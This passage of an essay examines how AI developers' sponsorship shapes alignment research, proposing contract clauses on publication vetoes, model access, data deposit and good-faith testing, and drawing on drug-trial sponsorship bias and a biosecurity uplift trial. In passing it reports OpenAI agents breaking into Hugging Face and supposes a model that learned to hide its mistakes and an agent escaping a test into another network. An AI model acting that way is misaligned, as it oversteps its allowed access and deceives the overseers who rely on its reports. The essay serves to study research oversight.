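This clause gives the sponsor a veto over publication. If the sponsor refuses, the university may have to prove in court that the refusal was unreasonable. By then the student will probably have graduated, and a newer model will have replaced the one she tested.

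A veto also makes favourable results less informative. In the earlier example, one clean report from a thorough search lowered the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 17%. Suppose instead that the developer pays five teams to search independently, can block any report, and cites one clean report if it gets one. If the flaw exists, each team has an 80% chance of finding it, so the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When the developer has a clean report to cite, the chance of a flaw is then about 40%, but a reader who sees only that report will still think it is about 17%.

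Developers do have good reasons to read a paper first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. A draft might also quote users' private conversations or print a working attack on a safeguard that is still in use. A clause can deal with all of these without giving the sponsor a general power to refuse:

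> The Researcher will send the Sponsor each paper 30 days before submitting it. Within that time, the Sponsor may ask the Researcher to remove or delay specific passages that would (a) reveal personal data, (b) give someone the means to carry out a serious attack, or (c) reveal a trade secret that the Sponsor marked as confidential when supplying it. An unfavourable finding is not grounds for objection. If the Sponsor does not object in time, the Researcher may publish. If the parties disagree, the referee named in this agreement will decide within 14 days. Revisions do not start a new review unless they add confidential material. If the Sponsor cites the work publicly, the Researcher may publish all of it, apart from passages removed under this clause.

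Requiring the sponsor to mark trade secrets in advance stops it from claiming that something is secret after reading an unwelcome result. The rule on revisions matters because three 30-day rounds would delay a paper by three months. The last sentence prevents a developer from quoting one reassuring line from a study that nobody else can read. The sponsor can still point out errors, but the researcher decides whether to change the text.

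### What developers currently allow

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them publicly. The third level provides similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is at the third level, and Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is at the first level.

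A university that agrees to the first level is therefore accepting a veto. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, so the first level may be a trial period. But an evaluator hoping to move to a higher level has a reason to please the company, as does a researcher hoping for another grant.

OpenAI's terms vary too. Lawyers had good reason to check METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol for trade secrets or breaches of privacy law, but it is hard to see why the communications staff also had to approve it.

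Apollo Research, one of the organisations in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessors, has better terms, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. That last condition is difficult to enforce, because a passage can be both confidential and embarrassing. However, Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

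Transluce, another assessor, is more tightly restricted. According to thezvi, it cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI never releases such a model, the public may never learn what Transluce found.

Another procedure lets the company decide which of its secrets become public while the evaluator writes the conclusions. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This protects secrets well, but a company could still weaken a conclusion by refusing to release the fact that supports it. A university copying this procedure should therefore limit the grounds for refusal.

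OpenAI promises that teams in its $2 million research programme on AI and children will control their conclusions and publish negative findings, which sounds closer to what a university should want. OpenAI announced the money when, at the Paris Peace Forum, it signed a charter on protecting children in the age of AI. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the charter includes protections for the programme's independence. The announcement did not name the teams, give a timetable or explain how the money would be divided. A team that joins should get the promises written into its own contract, along with a limit on any review period. It should also ask whether OpenAI will supply usage records, because control over the conclusions is much less useful if researchers cannot get the data they need to reach them.

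### A referee instead of a veto

The referee decides whether a disputed passage falls under one of the named grounds, and whether a smaller cut would solve the problem. Both parties should choose the referee when they sign, before either knows the results. The sponsor can pay the fee, provided it pays in advance and the amount does not depend on the decision. The referee reads the full draft under a confidentiality agreement and needs to understand both computer security and AI research. Few people do, and many of them have worked for a developer, so the university may have to accept two referees with different backgrounds.

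METR has already done part of a referee's job. METR (2025) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. But METR was only giving an opinion, and a referee needs the power to decide. Under its newer agreement, METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the missing information. That puts pressure on Anthropic, but readers who cannot see the passage cannot tell who is right.

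A referee can often protect a legitimate secret by delaying or removing a small part of a paper.

| Reason for confidentiality | What the researcher can publish at once | What she holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could exploit a flaw | The flaw's existence, its seriousness and how often the attack worked | The working attack, until the developer fixes the flaw or 90 days pass |
| The knowledge would stay dangerous, such as steps for making a biological weapon | The design of the test and the overall result | The dangerous details, for as long as the referee considers them dangerous |
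| Users have a right to privacy | Totals and averages for groups too large to identify anyone | Individual conversations and identities |
| The developer would lose a trade secret | The conclusion and the general kind of evidence | The marked secret, with a note that something is missing |

The 90-day limit gives the developer a reason to repair the flaw, and the referee could extend it once if the repair is difficult. If even admitting that a flaw exists would help an attacker find it, the referee could delay the whole finding for the same period.

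Trade secrets are the hardest case. In a report carried by NDTV, Reuters says it was told that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Suppose a team concludes that a model learned to hide mistakes because of one step in its training, which the developer considers secret. The researcher could publish the finding that training caused the behaviour without describing the step. The referee, who has read the evidence, could add a sentence confirming that it supports the claim. Readers would learn less than from a full paper, but far more than if nothing were published.

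The university could also record how long each review took and publish the figures every year. Researchers could then study delay and secrecy in alignment research, as Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2015) did among industry-sponsored academics.

### Access to the model and its withdrawal

A right to publish does not help a team that never gets to run its experiment. A weak access clause might say:

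> The Sponsor will provide the access it considers appropriate and may change or withdraw it at any time.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). They warn that evaluators often have too little model access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. They propose a common way of classifying access. This would also help a university, which could ask for a defined level of access instead of arguing over what "appropriate" means.

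A contract can specify the length of access more easily than its quality. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an external evaluator before a model's release, one developer answered more than three weeks and another more than two weeks. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face had only two days on site at first and six in total after further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A doctoral student might need six days just to set up her software.

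OpenAI's newer pilot gives assessors more time. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is intended for early 2027. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

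The pilot still falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Huo that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases. The commentator thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the pilot is better than nothing and praises the choice of assessors, which seems fair.

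Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. This suggests that a developer can offer much broader access than OpenAI's pilot did while keeping some information secret, although the arrangement is too new to show how well it works.

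Developers also have security reasons for limiting access. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, isolates the systems and decides when to stop. Those are sensible things to control. A capable model without its safeguards could do real damage from a badly secured university network. But the developer can require a secure room or a monitored connection without keeping a right to withdraw access whenever it likes. A better clause would be:

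> The Sponsor will give the Researcher access to the model version named in Schedule A, with and without its safeguards, for 26 weeks. If the Sponsor changes the model or its filters during that time, it will give the Researcher a dated description of the change. The Sponsor may suspend access only to deal with a specific security or legal problem, which it will describe in writing, and will extend the 26 weeks by the time lost. The Researcher may publish a list of what the Sponsor refused, changed or withdrew.

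### Talking to the developer's staff

Employees can tell an outsider where to look, so the agreement should cover conversations as well as files. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

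This rule protects OpenAI from a misheard remark or a junior employee's guess. But a true warning may stay private if the only evidence for it is what someone said. A university could ask the developer to confirm, correct or refuse each statement within 14 days, so that the developer cannot delay a paper by not answering.

The developer's employees need protection too. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason involved improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to answer outsiders' questions. In the agreement, the developer could promise not to punish anyone for answering truthfully within the agreed scope. The agreement should also require the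 developer to replace a departing contact within ten days, because the project may otherwise stall.

### Ownership and licences

A sponsor might ask for this:

> All data, software, inventions and other results of the project belong to the Sponsor.

The owner of a dataset can stop the researchers from sharing it, even if another clause lets them publish a paper about it. Other teams could not then check the paper. If the sponsor owns a safety benchmark, it could also keep the questions private and tune its models to them, while its rivals' models are tested without that tuning.

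The developer usually needs permission to use the results more than it needs to own them. The Alignment Project's terms, which leave ownership with the researchers' institution and give the fund a broad licence, are a better starting point:

> The University owns the results. The Sponsor may use them in its research and products without paying a royalty, but may not stop anyone else from using them. Each party keeps what it owned before the project. The Sponsor will not train its models on any test that the University has marked as secret.

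A company that pays for most of a project may object that its rivals get the results for free. The contract could give it a few months' head start on using a new tool, provided this does not delay the paper. If someone wants to patent an invention, the lawyers can file an application during the 30-day review. But there is a strong argument against exclusive rights of any length for a safety method, because it would also benefit other companies' customers.

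The contract also has to specify what researchers may do with the model's answers. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), since archived, barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. If a team trains a small monitor on thousands of a model's answers and wants to publish it, the company might argue that the monitor competes with its products. The university should get explicit permission to train and release such tools, even if the current terms look more permissive, because a company can change its general terms during a three-year project.

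### Depositing data and logs

Many confidentiality agreements contain a sentence like this:

> When the project ends, the Researcher will return or destroy all of the Sponsor's confidential information.

If "confidential information" includes the model's answers, the team has to destroy the evidence for its own paper. Nobody could then check whether the team left out failed runs, or answer a developer who later disputed the result. Full logs are especially important when AI agents do the analysis, because someone may want to go back and read the original files. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to agents, and they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

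An independent archive can keep the logs without making all of them public:

> The Researcher will deposit complete logs with the archive named in Schedule B within 30 days of the last experiment. The archive will release them with the paper, except material the Researcher may withhold under the publication clause. It will keep the withheld material for ten years and show it to any qualified person the referee approves. Neither party may ask the archive to delete it unless the law requires it.

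The archive should also publish a digital fingerprint of the complete logs, which is a short code computed from the files. Changing the files later would change the code, so an approved reader can confirm that she has the original version.

Restricting who can see a file is a practical alternative to destroying it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A small university group may not be able to run such a system itself, which is another reason to pay a specialist archive.

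### Termination

A sponsor may want the freedom to leave:

> The Sponsor may end this agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

A developer that dislikes an early result could use this clause to stop the work before the team has enough data for a paper. Even if it never does, the laboratory knows that it could lose its salaries in a month. A fairer version separates a researcher who has broken the agreement from a sponsor that has changed its mind:

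> The Sponsor may end this agreement if the Researcher commits a serious breach and does not correct it within 30 days. If the Sponsor ends the agreement for any other reason, it will pay the project's salaries for six more months. It will also leave the Researcher's access in place for that time, unless doing so would create a serious security risk. The clauses on publication, data, disclosure and legal protection will continue after the agreement ends.

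Like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's notice period, the six months of salaries protect the team's jobs. They also make it more expensive for the sponsor to leave because of a bad result. If salaries are £10,000 a month, leaving costs the sponsor £60,000 instead of £10,000.

The last sentence probably matters more than the money. If the right to publish ended with the contract, the sponsor could block publication by ending the contract. No clause can make a developer renew a grant, however, so a team that expects to criticise its sponsor should ask for several years of funding at the start.

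### Disclosure of funding

Sponsors often propose confidentiality for the agreement itself:

> Neither party will disclose the existence or terms of this agreement without the other's written consent.

As FrontierMath's contributors discovered, people can then work on a project for months without knowing who is paying for it. A university should insist on the opposite:

> Either party may disclose that this agreement exists, who supplies the money and how much, and every term that affects access or publication. The Researcher will give this information to all contributors before they start work and include it in every paper.

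Readers need to know about access as well as money. METR's *Featured Research* says METR takes no payment for its assessments of companies, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR also lists Google DeepMind as having provided such help. METR says its reports disclose any conflict of interest it has been unable to mitigate.

The disclosure should also cover plans that could change the relationship, such as a possible job or takeover. These can create a conflict similar to owning shares in the company being assessed, which Anthropic says its evaluators should not do. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work may be closer to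 consulting than to an outside audit. The work can still be useful if readers know this.

Papers should quote the publication clause, since a sentence such as "the sponsor had no role in publication" could omit a right to review. Kasenda and colleagues (2016) compared the publication rights in clinical-trial protocols with what the published papers disclosed. Nobody could make that comparison for alignment research if universities kept their agreements secret.

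### Legal protection for good-faith testing

The most dangerous clause for a safety researcher may be in the standard terms that people usually accept, without negotiation, when they open an ordinary account. Safety testing can resemble the behaviour these terms forbid. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, banned "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. A team that wanted to measure how easily a thief could copy a model by asking it many questions would have had to break those terms.

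The company might close the account, or sue the researcher or her university. Even if it never did, a university's lawyers might tell her to choose a safer topic. A research agreement should say:

> The Sponsor authorises the Researcher and her team to test the systems in Schedule A by the methods listed there, even where the Sponsor's terms of service forbid those methods. The Sponsor will not sue them, report them to the authorities or close their accounts for testing in good faith. Good faith means staying within the schedule, avoiding personal data where possible, stopping if a test causes harm, and telling the Sponsor within 24 hours. An honest mistake that the team reports promptly is not bad faith.

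The list of methods protects both sides. A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping someone from stealing its model and calling it research. The researcher no longer has to guess whether a particular attack would break the rules. If she thinks of a new method halfway through, she can ask to add it, and the developer should have to answer within a week.

A developer can give permission only for its own systems. If an AI agent escapes from a test and enters another company's network, the clause won't stop that company from suing, and a prosecutor may not consider it binding. The agreement should therefore specify who is responsible for isolating the model and who pays if the isolation fails. The developer should pay when the failure is in software it supplied, because a university cannot inspect all of it.

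Researchers without an agreement also need protection. They are unusually independent because they can test public models without the developer's money or help, but they have nobody to negotiate with. A developer could publish a similar promise covering anyone who tests its public models in good faith. The developer might exclude the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and ask people to apply before working on them.

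### When the developer refuses

A university that cannot get every clause should compromise on access to the model before it compromises on the right to publish. A team with limited access can still write an honest paper that explains what it could not examine, but a sponsor with a veto may prevent the team from reporting its findings, however much access it had.

The university should also consider what kind of work it is agreeing to do. OpenAI distinguishes between independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model and give their views. A developer can reasonably keep a specialist's informal advice private. An academic may want to give such advice because it could make the model safer, as long as the company does not publicly present it as an independent evaluation.

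A university has more bargaining power if other universities refuse the same terms. Mello and colleagues (2005) asked medical schools which sponsor clauses they would accept. Computer science departments could compare their own policies in the same way and publish a short list of clauses they will all refuse. A developer that wants academic researchers would then find it harder to get a veto over publication by going to another university.

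## Judging a sponsored study from outside

Most readers of a sponsored study, such as regulators, journalists and other researchers, had no say in its contract and have to judge the study from the published paper and whatever else is public. It helps to know how much sponsorship has shifted findings in other fields, and the best measurements come from medicine.

### What sponsorship did to drug trials

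Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have favourable results and 67% favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

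The sponsored studies randomised patients and followed them up about as well as the others did, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who checked only these standard features would therefore have missed the problem. Comparing each paper's conclusions with its own results would have been more likely to reveal it, because the two agreed less often in sponsored studies.

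The review cannot show how much of the difference sponsorship caused. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, or test their drugs against weak competitors. Either practice would produce more favourable results even if every researcher reported everything.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with both problems by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

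Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was a sponsor. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to rank as the most effective treatment. The choice of drugs cannot explain the difference, so this design comes much closer to isolating the effect of sponsorship. But it cannot rule out unreported differences between trials, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

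The differences Oostrom could observe, such as dosage, trial length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, although that estimate is very uncertain. Publication explained much more. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and this link was much weaker for other trials. She found only 77 unpublished trials, so she had to estimate how many more there were. If each of the 77 was one of four similar trials, including the missing ones would halve the sponsorship effect. If every trial in her sample, published or not, was one of four, including the missing ones would remove about 90% of the effect.

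From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered before they enrolled patients. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, but only at the 10% significance level, and only 12% of the sample was registered. Other reporting rules and habits changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, offer some further support for its role. They found a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the 5% significance threshold among drug trials not registered in advance.

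Publishing a protocol does not seem to be enough to prevent bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a full protocol available and 84% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The source of funding mattered more, with 92% of trials favouring the sponsor when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost. Successful trials attract more citations, which probably raises all of these figures.

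### What is known about AI

Research on industry influence in AI mostly counts money and citations. In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on medicine. They found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point worked for a large technology company or received funding or an award from one, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates most of today's alignment funding. It also treats a small award from years ago the same as a current grant.

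Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when their data end. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers that acknowledged no funding. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. Readers who follow citations to find evidence will therefore see more industry-funded work than its share of the literature would suggest. Companies may choose better researchers or more popular topics, which could explain the higher citation rates.

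Neither study measures bias in alignment findings. Nobody appears to have published a study that does, so we do not know whether a developer's money makes a safeguard look better, or by how much. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates how companies respond to tests of their models, leaves sponsored benchmarks to future work and gives OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath as the real example.

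The closest evidence comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers in leading journals and found that ties to companies were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but researchers who study users may also just need the companies' help more often. The study did not test whether papers with ties reached different conclusions from papers without them.

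### Ties that authors do not disclose

A paper's competing-interests statement may reveal little about its authors' ties to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for authors who, within the journal's disclosure period, had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or collaborated with their staff. They found at least one such author on 49% of the papers they checked, but only 20% of the papers mentioned a tie anywhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

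Some of these ties are slight, and a researcher who once wrote a paper with a Google employee may feel no loyalty to Google. But the count also misses a lot of company funding. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this.

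Undisclosed ties have also been an issue in the debate about AI regulation. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024, argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. Future regulation could affect all of these companies.

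In October 2024, the article's authors or publisher added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article expressed only their personal views. The note does not name the companies, so readers still have to look them up. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which seems too strong, because the authors are prominent and their company roles were well known in the field. But a legislator might not know about those roles, and listing them would have taken one line.

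The affiliations do not show that the article is wrong. Casper and colleagues, who want governments to act sooner, respond to its argument separately, saying that a high standard of proof can delay the rules that would make companies produce the evidence.

### Studies that nobody sees

Even full disclosure of funding and affiliations would not reveal studies that the sponsor never published. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of working, and each study of it is right 80% of the time. If a developer commissions one study and publishes it whatever the result, a favourable result raises the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to 80%.

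Now suppose the developer commissioned three studies, only one was favourable, and it published that one. Someone who knew all three results would calculate:

Chance of exactly one favourable result if the safeguard works: 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.096
Chance of exactly one favourable result if it does not: 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384
Probability that it works: 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.384) = 0.2

The safeguard has an 80% chance of working in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, even though the published paper might be identical in both and its methods might be excellent.

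Readers rarely know the hidden results, but they may be able to guess the sponsor's habits. Suppose the developer commissions three studies and always shows one favourable study if it has any. It will have at least one to show 99.2% of the time if the safeguard works (1 − 0.2³) and 48.8% of the time if it does not (1 − 0.8³). When a reader sees a favourable study, the probability that the safeguard works is then:

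0.992 / (0.992 + 0.488) ≈ 0.67

| Studies commissioned | Probability that the safeguard works if the sponsor shows a favourable study | Probability if it shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 73% | 6% |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | Less than 0.1% |

A reader learns almost nothing from a favourable study that the sponsor picked from ten, so the number of studies commissioned matters as much as the published result. Unpublished studies can be informative too. If a developer is known to have paid for three studies of a safeguard and has published none of them long after they should have finished, a reader should suspect that the results were unfavourable.

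A reader who does not know how many studies the developer commissioned has to allow for the possibilities. Suppose she thinks one and three are equally likely. After seeing a favourable study, she is 72% confident that the safeguard works. She should also be more suspicious that other studies were hidden, raising her probability that there were three from 50% to about 60%, because a developer that commissions three is more likely to get a favourable result.

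These figures apply if errors in the three studies are independent. If all three teams used the same faulty test, they would tend to get the same answer, and the developer would gain less by choosing among them. But a second or third favourable study would also add less to the reader's confidence.

### A procedure for readers

A reader can check most sponsored studies in six steps:

1. Trace the money to its source. If a foundation or a pooled fund paid, find out who supplies its money and what they own.
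2. Find out who held each of the five powers: choosing the question, designing the study, controlling access to the model, deciding on publication and deciding on the next grant.
3. Look for a registration and a full log of the runs. Check the date of the registration, and list anything that changed afterwards.
4. Count the studies that the sponsor commissioned on the same question, including any that it announced and never published.
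5. Compare the paper with the sponsor's summary of it, and compare the paper's conclusions with its own results.
6. Look for a replication by someone who is paid differently.

Some of the answers will not be public, but the reader can write to the authors and ask, for example, whether anyone else had to approve the paper and whether the sponsor paid other teams to study the same question. An author who is free to answer can usually do so in two sentences. If the author replies that the contract forbids an answer, the reader learns that the contract limits what the author can disclose about the study.

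### Applying the procedure to a biosecurity trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. The study concerns misuse rather than alignment, but the developers' industry body helped pay for it, and developers have an obvious interest in results that make their models look less dangerous.

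The question mattered because models were doing very well on written tests, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn the models' knowledge into practical skill. In an account of the trial published by METR (2026), one co-author notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

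The trial received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers; Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, whose wealth came from Hewlett-Packard. The paper names all three but does not give the amounts, so readers cannot tell how much of the trial the developers paid for. The acknowledgements disclose the Forum's funding, but the authors declare no competing interests, and someone who read only that declaration would not learn that the Forum was a funder.

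The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at six companies, including the three whose models were tested, also helped with the design and operations. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, and the developers presumably had to arrange at least some of that access. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Such a board is reasonable when a paper might help someone build a weapon, but the paper does not explain how the board made decisions, or whether a funder's representative could have blocked publication alone. A reader should ask the researchers about that first. The researchers would also need more money, and probably more help from the developers, to repeat the trial with newer models.

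The researchers registered the trial before it began and the detailed statistical plan after it had started, but before they knew which participants were in which group. They made several changes along the way, including cutting the amount of virus a participant had to produce to one-fifth of the original target, because they had supplied too little material to reach it. They made this change after the trial ended but before they could compare the groups, so they could not have chosen the new target to favour either one. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The analysis code is public, but the paper's data statement links only to the registration documents, so a reader who wants the participants' full records may have to ask for them.

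Hong and colleagues mention a few earlier laboratory studies, all small or short, including work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers do not have to register such studies, so outsiders cannot count the ones that companies ran or commissioned but did not publish. This gap is the weakest part of the evidence, and Hong and colleagues could not have filled it.

It makes sense to compare a paper with the research team's own summary of it. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, accurately reports that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the main measure. But it describes the core tasks as those needed "to synthesize a virus from scratch", which makes the trial sound more realistic than it was. According to the paper, participants did the tasks separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The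 summary also reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper gives 21 of 22. The summary's figure may cover only the core tasks, but a reader would need to check.

The paper's discussion goes slightly beyond its results in one place, where it states that AI improved performance at growing cells. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at this, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant only among people who attended nearly every session. If this is a bias, it does not favour the developers, because it makes their models look more useful to someone with bad intentions.

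A developer could mislead people more seriously by quoting the main result without its uncertainty. So few people finished the core tasks that the researchers estimated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% likely if AI had no effect and 64% likely if it doubled the odds. For a reader who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely, such a result raises the probability of no effect only from 50% to about 60%. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the average success rate with AI was an estimated 1.42 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

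**Replication.** Hong and colleagues describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind, so no team with different funding has run a comparable one. They also warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Citing the trial as evidence of safety in a 2026 model's system card would go against that warning.

The small number of people who finished the trial and the age of the models are probably more serious weaknesses than the developers' involvement, and they would be weaknesses whoever had paid. The researchers made it hard for anyone to tamper with the comparison, and they discuss the signs that AI helped as well as the main null result.

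### When funding should change a reader's mind

A sponsor can fairly object that its money does not make a finding false, and that a critic who points to the funding has not found a mistake in the data. If the finding is a proof that a computer can check, this objection almost completely answers the concern about funding.

Most readers cannot check an experiment that way. They have to treat the published paper as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the paper came to be published. In the hidden-studies example, the same favourable paper could justify 80%, 67% or 20% confidence, depending on what else the sponsor had commissioned and what it withheld. Readers who know who funded a study can tell which results might be missing.

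The size of the sponsorship effect varies between fields, so subtracting a fixed amount from every sponsored result would be a mistake. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. Cochrane found a far smaller gap for drugs and devices.

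Company-sponsored studies sometimes report smaller benefits than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this in animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want an accurate answer first, and an AI developer testing a safeguard it may install has a similar reason. The company-sponsored statin studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (95% compared with 75%), although that difference could be due to chance.

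Other researchers and funders have interests too. An academic with no industry money may have built her career on the method she is testing, and a foundation that fears AI may prefer alarming results. The same six steps apply to their studies. Dismissing all company-funded studies would also discard some of the most careful ones, as the better blinding in company-sponsored drug trials suggests.

How a study was funded should therefore affect how much checking its result needs. Suppose a regulator wants to be at least 80% sure that a safeguard works before she relies on it. One favourable study is enough if the developer commissioned only that study and would have published it whatever the result. If the developer may have picked it from three studies, she is only 67% sure and needs another study from a team that will publish whatever it finds. A favourable result from that team would raise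 her confidence to 89%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 34%.

The developer could spare her this by registering all three studies at the start and publishing every result. If all three were favourable, she could be about 98% sure that the safeguard works, without paying for another study. If the safeguard does work, this would happen about half the time. In most of the remaining cases, two of the three results would be favourable, and she could still be 80% sure.
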